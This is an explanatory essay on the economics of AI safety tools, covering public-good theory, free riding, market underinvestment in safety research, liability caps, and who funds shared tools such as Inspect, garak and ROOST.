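# AI safety tools as public goods: who supplies them, who benefits and who controls them

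## Safety tools and the meaning of a public good

AI safety tools are the software, models, datasets and methods that people use to test, monitor, explain or improve the safety of AI systems. A company that runs a chatbot might use them to find out whether the chatbot will help a stranger write malware, or to stop it from repeating one customer's account number to another. Safety tools tend to cost a lot to develop and very little to copy, and part of their benefit reaches people who never paid for them. Economists call goods roughly like this public goods, and worry that private firms will supply too few of them. How well the term fits depends on the tool and on what "safety" means.

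### What the tools are

An evaluation framework is software that runs a set of tests on a model and scores the results. One example is Inspect, which the UK government's AI Security Institute develops and gives away. A researcher supplies the test items, such as a few hundred requests for help with a cyberattack, and Inspect sends them to each model being compared and logs the answers.

Safety classifiers are usually smaller models that read the inputs or outputs of a larger model and flag anything that should not get through. The French AI company Mistral runs one on its own servers. Developers send it text and get back scores for categories such as violence. Vulnerability scanners test a system by attacking it. Nvidia's garak, for instance, sends a system known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and lists the ones that worked.

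Interpretability tools let researchers examine what happens inside a model, not only its answers. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a published collection of sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate the mixed internal signals of the Gemma 2 models into features that a person may be able to name. Safety training methods change the model itself. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written list of principles and rewrites it. Later training rewards the answers that an AI judge prefers under the same principles.

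AI labs build safety tools for their own models and release some of these tools. Government institutes and nonprofits such as EleutherAI publish theirs, and startups sell filtering and scanning to companies that have no safety team. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 experts that Mozilla and Columbia University held in November 2024. It describes a young, fast-growing supply in which people duplicate each other's work and the tools are often incompatible. This affects developers who build on open models most, because the closed models that companies serve over the internet mostly come with some filters already in place.

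### Rivalry, excludability and free riding

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for everyone else, as with a sandwich. It is excludable if the supplier can keep out people who do not pay. The two properties give four types, which *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a study of whether AI systems can earn the public-good label, illustrates with everyday cases:

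| | Supplier can keep non-payers out | Supplier cannot keep them out |
|---|---|---|
| **Use leaves less for others** | Private good: food, clothing | Common-pool resource: fish stocks, groundwater |
| **Use leaves no less for others** | Club good: streaming services, toll roads | Public good: national defence, street lighting |

Definitions of "public good" vary slightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the common one, that a public good must be both non-rival and non-excludable. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Market successes and failures* treats non-rivalry as the main property and gives "excludable public good" as another name for a club good. The stricter definition suits safety tools better because much of the argument about them concerns who can exclude whom.

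An externality is a cost or benefit to someone outside a transaction. Factory fumes are the usual example of a harmful one. Research produces beneficial ones, which economists call spillovers, because others can use a discovery that one team paid for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, describes AI safety research as producing such spillovers and adds that its costs are mostly fixed and come up front.

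Free riding means using a shared good while leaving others to provide it. The economist Scott Barrett gives the example of stargazing in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). If somebody cuts light pollution, everyone nearby sees more stars, and there is no way to charge them for the view, so each neighbour has a reason to wait for someone else to do it. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), AI developers have the same incentive to wait for one another to invest in safety.

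### Which parts of AI safety qualify

Constitutional AI has been a public good in the full sense since Anthropic published the method. Any number of developers can train models with it without leaving less of it for others, and Anthropic can no longer take it back. But training requires chips and engineers, and two labs cannot use the same chip or engineer at once. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (March 2025), Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argued that across the whole field, the knowledge that safety research produces often behaves like a public good, while the computing power, money and talent that go into it are rival and excludable.

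Mistral's classifier is a club good only because Mistral keeps it on its own servers. Serving one more customer uses a little computing and takes almost nothing from the others, but Mistral can refuse anyone it likes. If Mistral published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the same classifier would become a public good without any change to how it works.

Ideas and software are generally non-rival but partially excludable. Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) built a theory of economic growth on this observation about technology. Technology is non-rival by nature, but whether people can be excluded from it depends on law, secrecy and the owner's decisions. Barrett makes a similar point about fisheries, where open access results from the rules and a licence system can end it. He adds that nobody can restrict access to a true public good in this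 way. Strictly speaking, then, a safety tool is not a public good until its owner decides to release it. Licences and gated access let owners release a tool with varying restrictions. Hosted services can withhold information even from paying users. François and colleagues note that some return a verdict without the underlying probability scores, so developers cannot compute certain standard measures of a filter's accuracy.

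An auditor's time is a private good. She can't spend the same hour testing two competing labs' models, and she can turn down either job. Her findings are non-rival if the lab lets her publish them. Much safety work similarly combines scarce expert time with documents that can be freely copied.

Safety can also mean that a product is safe for the people who buy it. François and colleagues mention research that found invented treatments in pat records produced by medical speech-to-text tools. Hospitals would pay to avoid such errors, so vendors have a commercial reason to fix them. Strictly, the accuracy is a club good, because vendors can charge for access and one hospital's use of the software leaves no less for the others. Patients don't choose the vendor, so the harm these errors do to them is an externality.

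A lower risk of global catastrophe is the clearest public good of those discussed here. One person's benefit from it does not reduce anyone else's, and no company could sell it only to subscribers. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's later book on global public goods, says that pure public goods are rare and gives clean air and disease eradication as the closest examples. Catastrophe prevention belongs with these. It has no owner who could turn it into a different type of good by changing a setting, as the classifier's owner can.

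So "AI safety" refers to several different goods. The claim that safety is a public good and the claim that firms sell safety every day can both be right, because they can refer to different goods. Arguments about AI safety go wrong when people apply a conclusion about catastrophe risk to customer-service bots, or the reverse.

Benchmarks, the standard test sets used to compare models, don't fit the definition of a public good neatly. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) calls a well-designed frontier benchmark non-rival and non-excludable "once used as a public standard". The condition matters because a lab can exclude others from a test set it keeps private. The claim of non-rivalry seems weaker than the paper allows, because a developer that trains a model on the test questions spoils the test for everyone who relies on it, much as overfishing depletes a shared fishery. The paper also notes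 that a benchmark needs constant renewal as models improve.

### Sum, best shot and weakest link

How much of a public good a group ends up with depends partly on how its members' efforts combine. Economists had mostly assumed that the efforts add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Jack Hirshleifer, 1983) set out two other rules. Under a weakest-link rule the group gets only the smallest contribution, and under a best-shot rule it gets only the largest. If three firms put in 5, 3 and 1 units of effort, the group has 9 units under the sum rule, 5 under best shot and 1 under weakest link.

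Barrett's 2007 book *Why cooperate?* groups global public goods along the same lines, as single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts. It also has chapters on mutual restraint, where countries refrain from doing something, and on coordination, where they settle on a common standard.

Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer reliability and security, which is about as near to AI safety as the older literature gets. His picture is a city wall. Its strength may depend on the total work of the builders or on its lowest point, or there may be several walls and only the highest one counts. In his model each of two people chooses an effort *x*. The system works with probability *P*(*F*), where *F* is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the two efforts, and each extra unit of *F* raises *P* by less than the one before. A person who values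 a working system at *v* and pays *c* per unit of effort gets

*P*(*F*) · *v* − *c* · *x*.

Someone acting alone keeps adding effort until one more unit is worth exactly what it costs, so the person with the higher ratio of *v* to *c* wants more total effort. Under the sum rule, that person supplies all of it. Once the total reaches the level they want, the other person has no reason to add anything and free rides. The outcome is the same under best shot. Under weakest link, any effort above the other person's is wasted, so the two match each other at the level chosen by the person with the lower ratio.

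As a hypothetical example, let *P* = 1 − e^(−*F*), and give one firm a ratio of 20 and the other a ratio of 2. Under the sum or best-shot rule, the firm with the higher ratio supplies everything and the system works 95% of the time. Under weakest link, the firm with the lower ratio limits both, and the system works half the time. The result can be worse. If each firm expects the other to do nothing, both will do nothing, and neither would gain by changing course alone. Varian assumes here that both firms choose at the same time and consider only their own payoffs, which real firms and governments may not do.

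Safety work offers examples of all three rules. When many researchers pool jailbreak reports in one test set, their contributions roughly add up. A new method of formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified) is a best shot, because one team's success would serve everybody. Blomquist and colleagues use this example, and for weakest link they point to basic safety capacity and monitoring in every country where people develop or deploy AI, because an unsafe system built anywhere could endanger people everywhere. Their example of a sum is the joint development of safety assessment standards, which fits less well because Barrett puts common standards in a separate category.

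A developer without safeguards is the weakest link only if its model can do serious damage and defences elsewhere cannot absorb that damage. If its model is not very capable, the developer is in much the same position as Monaco or Montenegro in climate policy. Anomaly observes that these countries can do nothing and barely affect the result.

Hirshleifer and Barrett seem at first to disagree about which rule makes public goods hardest to supply. Hirshleifer found that the shortfall from the ideal amount tends to be mild under weakest link and worse than usual under best shot. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports laboratory experiments that support this result, with the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. Barrett, by contrast, expects countries to supply many best-shot goods with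 little difficulty.

Barrett and Hirshleifer measure different things. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods covers goods that are supplied either completely or not at all, at a cost *C*. If the country that benefits most gains more than *C* by itself, it will probably pay regardless of the others. Polio vaccine met that condition because the United States had enough reason to develop one alone. Vaccines for tropical diseases often don't meet it, because no rich country suffers from the disease, so they depend on joint funding or aid. Hirshleifer compares supply with an ideal amount. Under weakest link that ideal is modest, since every member has to contribute to every improvement, so supply can be close to the ideal and still be low. Varian's model also suggests that the small shortfall depends on the members being alike. With identical members, voluntary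 effort under weakest link exactly matches the ideal. When their costs differ, reliability falls as more members join, because each newcomer might be the weakest yet.

Polio also shows that a tool and the outcome it serves can be different kinds of public good. Knowledge of how to make the vaccine was a best-shot good, which the March of Dimes, a private American foundation, paid for and the whole world used. Eradication is a weakest-link good, because one country that fails to stop transmission keeps polio alive for everyone. AI safety tools plausibly have the same structure. One institute can write an excellent scanner and give it to every developer, but how well people are protected may still depend on the developer that never runs it.

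### The label in AI debates, 2016 and 2025

People applied Barrett's scheme to AI well before many safety tools existed. In *Friendly AI as a global public good*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2016) considered a future in which governments lead the development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Grace classed the technical problems, such as giving an AI system the right values and keeping it under control, as a single best effort comparable to asteroid defence. At least one country would probably have enough reason to try seriously to solve them, if countries were not racing each other. Grace thought mutual restraint would be harder, since whoever developed superintelligence first would have to refrain from seizing the benefits for one country or faction.

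The essay acknowledges that its government-led scenario did not match how AI was being developed at the time, and AI did not later develop that way either. The essay also does not address the weakest-link problem, in which safety depends on the least careful of many companies, because it considers a single superintelligence controlled by a state.

By 2024 the phrase had spread into international statements, though without a settled meaning. In March 2025 Blomquist and fifteen co-authors, from institutions that included Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Beijing-based Concordia AI, published a paper that tries to clarify it. They compare how four documents use the phrase. In a statement by Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice, it refers to safety protocols and verification methods. In the Manhattan Declaration, which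 21 researchers and policy specialists signed, it refers to scientific knowledge. In a Chinese report from the Shanghai World AI Conference, it refers to the capacity to govern AI, and in a document from a United Nations advisory body, it covers several of these along with development infrastructure.

Blomquist and colleagues do not choose between them, but describe layers of technical tools such as open-source evaluations, then scientific knowledge, then institutions and practices such as protocols for responding to incidents. They also separate the core good, AI systems that are safe and controllable, from the tools that help provide it, and they allow that the tools may be rival or excludable even where the core good is neither. That seems right, and it agrees with the cases above. Their argument that safety knowledge is non-excludable is weaker, because it rests partly on the field's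 custom of sharing open preprints and open-source code, through which new techniques eventually reach everyone. The owners of that knowledge choose to publish it and could stop.

The paper is conceptual, with no data of its own, and ends with a research agenda instead of policy proposals. It acknowledges problems with calling safety a public good. Calling safety everyone's responsibility can blur the responsibility of the few companies and states that build the most capable systems. Poorer countries may see safety requirements as obstacles to their development, imposed by those already ahead. Much safety work also makes AI more capable, which the paper calls the "safety-capability paradox". For example, a better understanding of a model's internals helps both the people overseeing it and the people trying to make it stronger. The paper sorts safety work into what can and cannot be kept separate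 from capability research, but evaluation frameworks appear on both lists, on the second when they need sophisticated AI reasoning to run.

The label "public good" can also be stretched too far, until it covers anything good. Anomaly criticised Barrett for doing this with human rights. Barrett had argued that protecting them benefits everyone, since people everywhere sympathise with the victims. Anomaly replied that, if that were the reason, covering up massacres would serve just as well and might be cheaper. He advised distinguishing what everyone in fact wants from what some moral theory says they should want. A lower risk of catastrophe easily passes that test. "Human agency", one of the framings that Blomquist and colleagues list, may not, because people disagree about how much of it they want and what would protect it.

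The paper also concedes that calling safety advances a public good could reduce their supply. If everyone expects a company to share its safety advances, the company still bears the whole cost of developing them, so it has less reason to start.

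## Why markets supply too little safety research and tooling

Economists have several reasons to expect that private firms will do too little safety work. The argument has five premises:

1. Safety research spills over to firms that did not pay for it.
2. Most of its cost is fixed, and the firm pays before it knows whether the work will succeed.
3. Much of the harm from an unsafe system falls on people who neither made it nor bought it.
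4. Buyers cannot see how safe a system is, so they cannot reward the safer one.
5. A firm can lose no more than it owns, however much harm it does.

Each premise, if true, is enough to reduce safety spending, so the argument can still hold if one or two are false. But the premises don't all hold for the same kinds of harm, and most of the evidence for them comes from other industries.

### Samuelson's condition

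The economist Paul Samuelson worked out in 1954 how much of a public good a group should buy. With a sandwich, the right amount is reached when the last one is worth to its eater exactly what it costs. But everyone uses the same unit of a public good at once, so Samuelson added their benefits together. The group should keep buying until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits (what each member gains from one more unit) equals the marginal cost (what that unit costs):

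*MB*₁ + *MB*₂ + … + *MB*ₙ = *MC*.

A firm acting alone weighs the whole cost against only its own benefit. Suppose four AI firms could all use the same set of safety tests. Each firm gains 10 − *q* million dollars from the *q*-th unit of testing, and each unit costs $8 million.

| Unit | Gain to each firm | Gain to all four | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 36 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 32 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 28 | 8 |
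| 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

A single firm gains by paying for the first unit and breaks even on the second. No firm buys the third, because it costs 8 and is worth only 7 to each firm, even though it is worth 28 to all four together. Voluntary supply therefore stops at 2 units. Samuelson's condition puts the efficient level where 4 × (10 − *q*) = 8, which is 8 units. The firms' total gain after costs is 52 at 2 units and would be 112 at 8. The gain of 52 is also unevenly divided. If one firm pays for both units, it gains 1 after costs, while each of the others gains 17 without paying.

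The four firms could fix this by splitting the bill, and a deal among so few is plausible. But they would still stop at 8 units. If people outside the industry also gain 4 from each unit, the efficient level rises to 9, and the firms have no reason to pay for the ninth. Cooperation between labs can therefore raise supply to the level that is best for the industry, but not to the higher level that is best for everyone.

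### Spillovers and fixed costs

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout argues that AI safety research has spillovers. Economists find that intangible assets such as algorithms spill over more than physical ones, and AI safety research is almost entirely intangible. Spillovers also tend to be large for basic research. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business and argues for compulsory insurance, so the paper's policy conclusions deserve some caution, but its argument about spillovers rests on ordinary economics.

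Safety work includes both applied and basic research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training then favours the kind they prefer. Labs have refined this technique for years because it improves their own products. Other areas are much younger, such as interpretability and the study of how to use a model safely when its developer does not trust it. Trout concludes that we should "strongly suspect" that there is too little exploratory work of this kind. The conclusion is rightly tentative, because Trout reasons from intangible assets in general and does not measure how much a safety finding is worth to its finder compared with everyone else.

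A lab can stop a spillover by keeping its finding secret, but rivals then have to repeat the work or do without it.

A firm with more customers can more easily recover the fixed costs of safety research. Suppose a safety filter costs $10 million to develop and prevents $1 of expected losses per customer, in a market of 20 million customers. A firm that serves the whole market avoids $20 million in expected losses, so it builds the filter. If four equal firms divide the market, each would avoid only $5 million, so none builds it. More competition can therefore mean less safety research, even when every firm bears the full cost of its own accidents. The evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout cites a 1986 study that found more pollution control in industries with fewer, larger firms, and later work that contradicts it.

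AI models themselves also have high fixed costs, which is a separate concern. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, training GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million, while answering one query costs a few cents. The leader in such a market can serve almost everyone cheaply, so a developer that can take the lead by skipping tests has a strong reason to do so. Models of AI races build on this idea. The report's historical example is early commercial aviation, where some airlines with thin margins cut corners on safety procedures to keep fares down. This is evidence that competitive pressure to neglect safety exists, but it is little evidence of how strong that pressure is among AI labs, many of which have investors willing to fund large losses.

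### Harm to outsiders and safety that buyers cannot see

If a chatbot gives a company's customers false information about refunds, the company will complain to the supplier. But if someone uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of a classmate, the classmate is not a customer of any company involved. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, use non-consensual intimate imagery as their example of a market failure, because the cost of developing the product does not include the harm to its victims. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) likewise says that market forces reward firms for protecting consumers, if imperfectly, but that harm to non-consumers remains an externality.

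Courts can make a firm pay for such harm, and a firm that expects to pay has a reason to prevent it. But Bengio and colleagues point out that it can be difficult to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that responsibility may lie with the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed it or the user. They leave open whether existing law is adequate for such cases. The premise about outsiders is therefore true, but its importance depends on each country's law.

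Buyers can see some aspects of safety but not others. Anyone can look up how often the main chatbots invent facts, and reviewers complain about unreliable code. Trout accepts that consumers can see everyday reliability fairly well, but thinks business customers are worse off because they may build a system deep into their operations without being able to foresee the consequences.

Rare failures are much harder to see. Suppose one model does something seriously dangerous once in a million requests and its rival once in ten million. A business that sends 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure in the first model and a 0.1% chance in the second. Since almost no customers of either model will see a failure, experience alone gives buyers no reason to pay more for the second, even though it is ten times safer.

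Third parties such as certifiers and insurers can test a system and stake their own reputation or money on the result, and several firms now sell insurance for AI failures. Trout admits that this weakens the case for a large market failure in ordinary product accidents. But the policies on sale in late 2025 covered small and medium losses, not catastrophes.

### The liability cap

A company that causes more damage than it can pay for goes bankrupt, and its victims bear the remaining losses. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, warns that some harms could exceed what developers can compensate.

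A hypothetical firm worth $1 trillion, whose model could cause $5 trillion of harm, would bear at most a fifth of that harm. A precaution that cut the chance of the disaster by one percentage point would be worth $50 billion to society but at most $10 billion to the firm. If the precaution cost $20 billion, a firm that looked only at its own finances would turn it down, and society would lose a net $30 billion.

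Several things can further reduce the share of losses that an AI firm bears. Victims may fail to prove their case. A government may rescue a company the economy depends on, sparing its owners part of the loss, though the *International AI Safety Report* describes the evidence that expected rescues encourage risk-taking as mixed. In the worst case, human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. An anonymous expert makes this point in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, and calls the result "privatized profits but socialized harms". The same expert adds that every lab's employees are in danger from every other lab's recklessness. The people who run AI companies would also die in an extinction, so they have a reason to avoid one, but it is far weaker than everyone's reasons combined.

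There is good evidence outside AI for the effect of the liability cap. Studies of environmental damage that Trout reviews find strong signs that firms take less care when they could not pay for the harm, and that compulsory insurance can help. However, precautions may cost a firm close to bankruptcy little, because the money would otherwise go to its victims. This effect weakens as accidents become less likely, so it gives little reason to expect firms to guard against catastrophes.

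Trout thinks Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a $20 billion liability. Many startups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise the money from investors who could refuse. These judgements rest on finances from 2025, and the leading labs' valuations have risen steeply since. Trout had previously treated the liability cap as the industry's main problem and was surprised to conclude that it isn't. Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

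That conclusion depends heavily on the $20 billion figure, which is roughly the most Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover, not an estimate of the worst AI could do. A $5 trillion loss would probably bankrupt any of these companies, so the cap may matter a great deal for a global accident even if it matters little for a large industrial one.

### Evidence from AI companies

The *International AI Safety Report* noted in January 2025 that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were "currently lacking". It based its case for underinvestment on economic theory and comparisons with other industries. A year later, Bengio and colleagues listed market failures as one of four kinds of obstacle to managing AI risk, along with gaps in scientific understanding, unequal access to information, and weak institutions and coordination. They wrote that market dynamics "may" pull company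 incentives away from what is best for society. They also reported limited evidence on whether leading labs' voluntary safety measures work in the long term, and cited a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

Trout offers some more direct signs of neglect. Journalists have reported that leading labs rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, or ran them only after releasing the model. OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling AI systems more capable than people. These are anecdotes, and a company can close a team and move its work elsewhere.

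In a survey of machine learning researchers, about 70% thought the field should give safety research more or much more priority. That figure is weak evidence of neglect, because researchers in many fields would say something similar about a worthy cause. But the survey used two descriptions of safety research, and fewer people chose "much more" when the examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions. Trout reads this as a sign that the neglect is worst for catastrophic risks. That fits the theory, since customers, courts and the prospect of financial losses put the least pressure on companies to reduce those risks.

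### Can customers pay for safety?

An obvious objection to this argument is that unsafe products lose customers. The *International AI Safety Report* acknowledges that a risky release could lose a company its users' trust, and that the long-term incentive to be safe may be stronger than short-term competition suggests. For example, invented facts keep AI out of banking and other work where mistakes are expensive. The firm that eliminates them stands to win a lot of business, so labs have a reason to care about the problem without a subsidy.

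Markets can also produce too much safety of this visible kind. When products are close substitutes, firms may overspend on improvements to take customers from each other. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds this tendency among competing firms that build on another company's model, though the company that supplies the model may still spend too little.

The objection holds for failures that customers experience, can attribute to the right company and dislike enough to leave over. It holds less well for rare failures, and hardly at all for harm to outsiders. For example, when someone uses a cheap chatbot to plan a cyberattack on a hospital, the chatbot's other buyers do not suffer.

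Advocates of commercial AI safety argue that safety can be a business in its own right, as cybersecurity became. Once data breaches were expensive enough, companies started paying for protection, and firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks grew large by selling it. Advocates add that a business finds out quickly whether anyone wants its product, whereas a charity can spend years on work that impresses donors but has no effect.

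In the four-firm example, suppose a vendor develops the tests, locks out anyone who doesn't pay, and charges each firm 2 per unit. Each firm buys 8 units, because a ninth would be worth less than 2 to it. The vendor collects a total of 8 per unit, which exactly covers its costs. The market reaches the efficient level for the four firms without charity or government.

That result assumes, generously, that the vendor knew what the tests were worth to each firm, that every firm valued them equally, and that nobody could copy them. If firms value the tests differently, a single price will shut out some that would have benefited, although serving them would have cost almost nothing. And even if all those assumptions hold, nobody buys the ninth unit, which is worth buying only because outsiders gain from it. A hospital that pays for accurate medical software, for example, has little reason to pay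 for research into whether next year's models could help someone build a biological weapon.

Cybersecurity has the same gap. A company pays to keep intruders away from its own data, but has less reason to care if criminals use its computers to attack someone else. Laws can make those attacks costly to the company through fines or liability, and the market for preventing them then grows. Commercial safety work therefore addresses part of the problem, and the size of that part depends on which harms governments make companies pay for.

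### Sharing a finding and producing one

Labs may also have a selfish reason to help each other with safety, because one lab's scandal can hurt them all. A customer whose chatbot can't solve a problem tries a competitor's. But if the chatbot does something alarming, the customer can't easily tell whether the competitor's is any safer, and may avoid AI altogether. On this view, labs should share their safety research while keeping their capability research to themselves.

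The idea that a scandal at one lab hurts every lab is hard to combine with the idea that customers reward the safer firm. If customers can tell careful labs from careless ones, a scandal at one lab sends business to the others, which then have less reason to help prevent it. Otherwise, every lab suffers, but no lab earns much by being safer than average. Each idea can be true of different failures. For example, customers would notice at once if a lab's chatbot refused fewer harmless requests, so the lab might well keep its method to itself.

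Even where labs gain from sharing safety research, they may not gain enough to do it in the first place. Suppose a safety finding costs a lab $10 million to produce and saves it $6 million directly. If its three rivals adopt the finding too, the lower risk of an industry-wide scandal saves the lab another $2 million. A lab that already had the finding would share it to gain that $2 million. But the lab would gain only $8 million in total from research that costs $10 million, so it doesn't do the research. If each rival would have gained $1 million, the industry's total gain would have been $11 million, and it has missed a profitable investment.

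Open publication by AI labs is weak evidence that they do enough safety research. It shows that the labs found it worthwhile to share the findings they had, but not how much research they decided against doing.

A shared reputation can lead companies to regulate themselves, though Trout considers the American nuclear industry an unusually successful case. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant owners realised that they were "hostages of each other", in a phrase Trout takes from a history of the period. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants and spreads good practice. Owners must belong to it to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer.

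But the reactor owners already had a financial stake in one another's safety, because a 1975 change in the law obliged them to share the cost of any disaster too large for ordinary insurance. They still built no effective body to police themselves until one of their reactors had partly melted down. The new institute also had the backing of a federal regulator that could take away an operator's licence. A common interest in safety clearly helped, but it took an accident and a regulator to make it very effective. For AI labs, policing themselves would be harder in one respect, because they compete for the same customers far more directly than power stations do.

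### How much to spend

Under Samuelson's condition, society should buy more safety as long as another unit is worth more than it costs. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to estimate how much that would be, starting from Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large.

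American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. On that basis, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. This doesn't mean spending that much, because the money may not remove the risk. In Jones's model, a society chooses the share *s* of its income to spend on reducing a one-time risk of extinction, and the best choice satisfies

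*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* · *δ* · *v*.

Here *δ* is the risk, *v* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, and *η*, the effectiveness of spending, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With *η* at 0.01, *δ* at 1% and *v* at 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the society should spend a little under 2% of its income.

The full calculation gives larger numbers. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% chance of extinction over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. When Jones varies the assumptions at random, the best spending level averages above 8% of GDP and is at least 1% in most cases. These calculations count only people alive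 today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no special concern for future generations, supports much more government spending on catastrophic risks.

With the other baseline values unchanged, Jones's formula puts the right amount of spending at zero once the risk falls below about a quarter of one percent. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand can therefore accept the entire model and conclude that nothing should be spent. The effectiveness of spending is just as important and even harder to know, since nobody has data on how much extinction risk a billion dollars removes. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, calls Jones's paper "admirably bold" and stresses the "huge uncertainty" about its parameters. Jones also says, in an article by Gilson (2026) for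 Stanford's business school, that he can't give the exact right number.

Actual spending on AI safety is hard to measure. Much of it happens inside companies, where engineers may be making a model safer and more useful at once, and any total depends on whether it counts training a chatbot to refuse rude requests. The frontier industry's entire research and development budget sets a ceiling, which Trout put at tens of billions of dollars a year in 2025. OpenAI's share in 2024 was an estimated $5 billion or more. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion. Even if all of that research money had gone to safety, the total would have fallen well short of the amount that Jones's model supports in most cases.

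If Jones's assumptions about the danger are even roughly right, a gap that wide means the world probably underspends on safety. But it doesn't show that spillovers or liability caps are the cause. Governments could pay for safety research and mostly haven't, which is a failure of politics as much as of markets. The people running AI labs may also believe the risk is low. Trout suggests they are a biased sample, because the company willing to build the most powerful system fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

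The gap also doesn't show that safety researchers could spend another $290 billion well next year. Jones's model takes the effectiveness of spending as a given, but in practice it depends on having trained people and worthwhile projects. The hundredth extra billion might achieve far less than the first. The money might also do more good paying for slower deployment than for research.

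## Who makes shared safety tools and who pays for them

Private firms have several reasons to supply too few safety tools, but developers can download several free tools for testing chatbots. Donors paid for some of these, and governments or companies that sell other products paid for others. One proposal would require AI developers to jointly fund safety tools through compulsory insurance. The payer's motive affects which tools exist and how long anyone maintains them.

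### Donors

In 1975 the economist Burton Weisbrod offered an explanation of nonprofits that fits AI safety fairly well. He argued that a government tends to supply a public good at the level the median voter wants, which leaves some voters wanting more. Firms can't charge for a public good, so these voters give money to a nonprofit instead.

Suppose five taxpayers split the cost of safety testing equally, and they want the government to spend $1, $2, $3, $6 and $12 million. A majority would vote down anything above $3 million, so the government spends $3 million. The two who wanted more may then donate, but they are unlikely to bring the total to $12 million, because a donor pays all of each extra dollar instead of the fifth they would pay through taxes. Each also has a reason to wait for the other to donate.

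Weisbrod's theory predicts the most nonprofit activity where people disagree most about how much of a good they want. People disagree enormously about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and in Jones's model the right amount to spend on preventing one depends heavily on that likelihood. People who think the risk is high have a reason to give, and some have enough money to make large donations.

Sampura Research, for example, is a nonprofit that former Google DeepMind researcher Rishub Jain helped start. It has raised $6.5 million and has pledges for another $4.2 million, according to NDTV Profit. It plans to build a "judge", in which people and AI together check whether another AI system is behaving unsafely. The AI might refer a case to a person when it is unsure. Jain and his colleagues studied the idea at DeepMind and found in 2024 that people and AI together spotted only slightly more problems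 than AI alone. Some of the team were discouraged, but Jain left the team and continued the work in his spare time, paying for some of the computing himself.

Jain then asked Coefficient Giving, a large funder in the effective altruism movement, for a small grant to cover his expenses. The funder encouraged him to return with a more ambitious plan and paid for 18 months of work. So philanthropy sustained a line of research that a well-funded company team had given up on. It is hard to say whether it should have, because the colleagues may have been right, and the founders accept that AI might prove to be the best judge of AI. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, doubts that general benchmarks of this sort mean much without specific uses in mind.

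The main weakness of relying on donors is that a few people's opinions, rather than votes or sales, decide what gets funded. One organisation began as a request for expenses that a funder encouraged its founders to expand, and it could close when the 18 months are up if the funder changes its mind.

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) has a wider set of backers. According to Mozilla's *ROOST*, it grew out of research at Columbia University that Mozilla supported with a small seed grant. A meeting of experts that Mozilla and Columbia held in November 2024 influenced some of its priorities. It launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with more than $27 million for its first four years, or about $7 million a year. *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (ROOST, 2025) lists Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and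 four philanthropic organisations as founding partners. According to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer*, the launch came as the big platforms were retreating from content moderation.

ROOST has three main tools. Discord donated Osprey, which applies a safety team's rules to activity on a platform as it happens and helps the team investigate abuse. ROOST bought the technology behind Coop from the company Cove. Coop sends suspicious content to human reviewers and reports child sexual abuse material to the American clearinghouse for it. ROOST and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that judges content against a policy the user writes.

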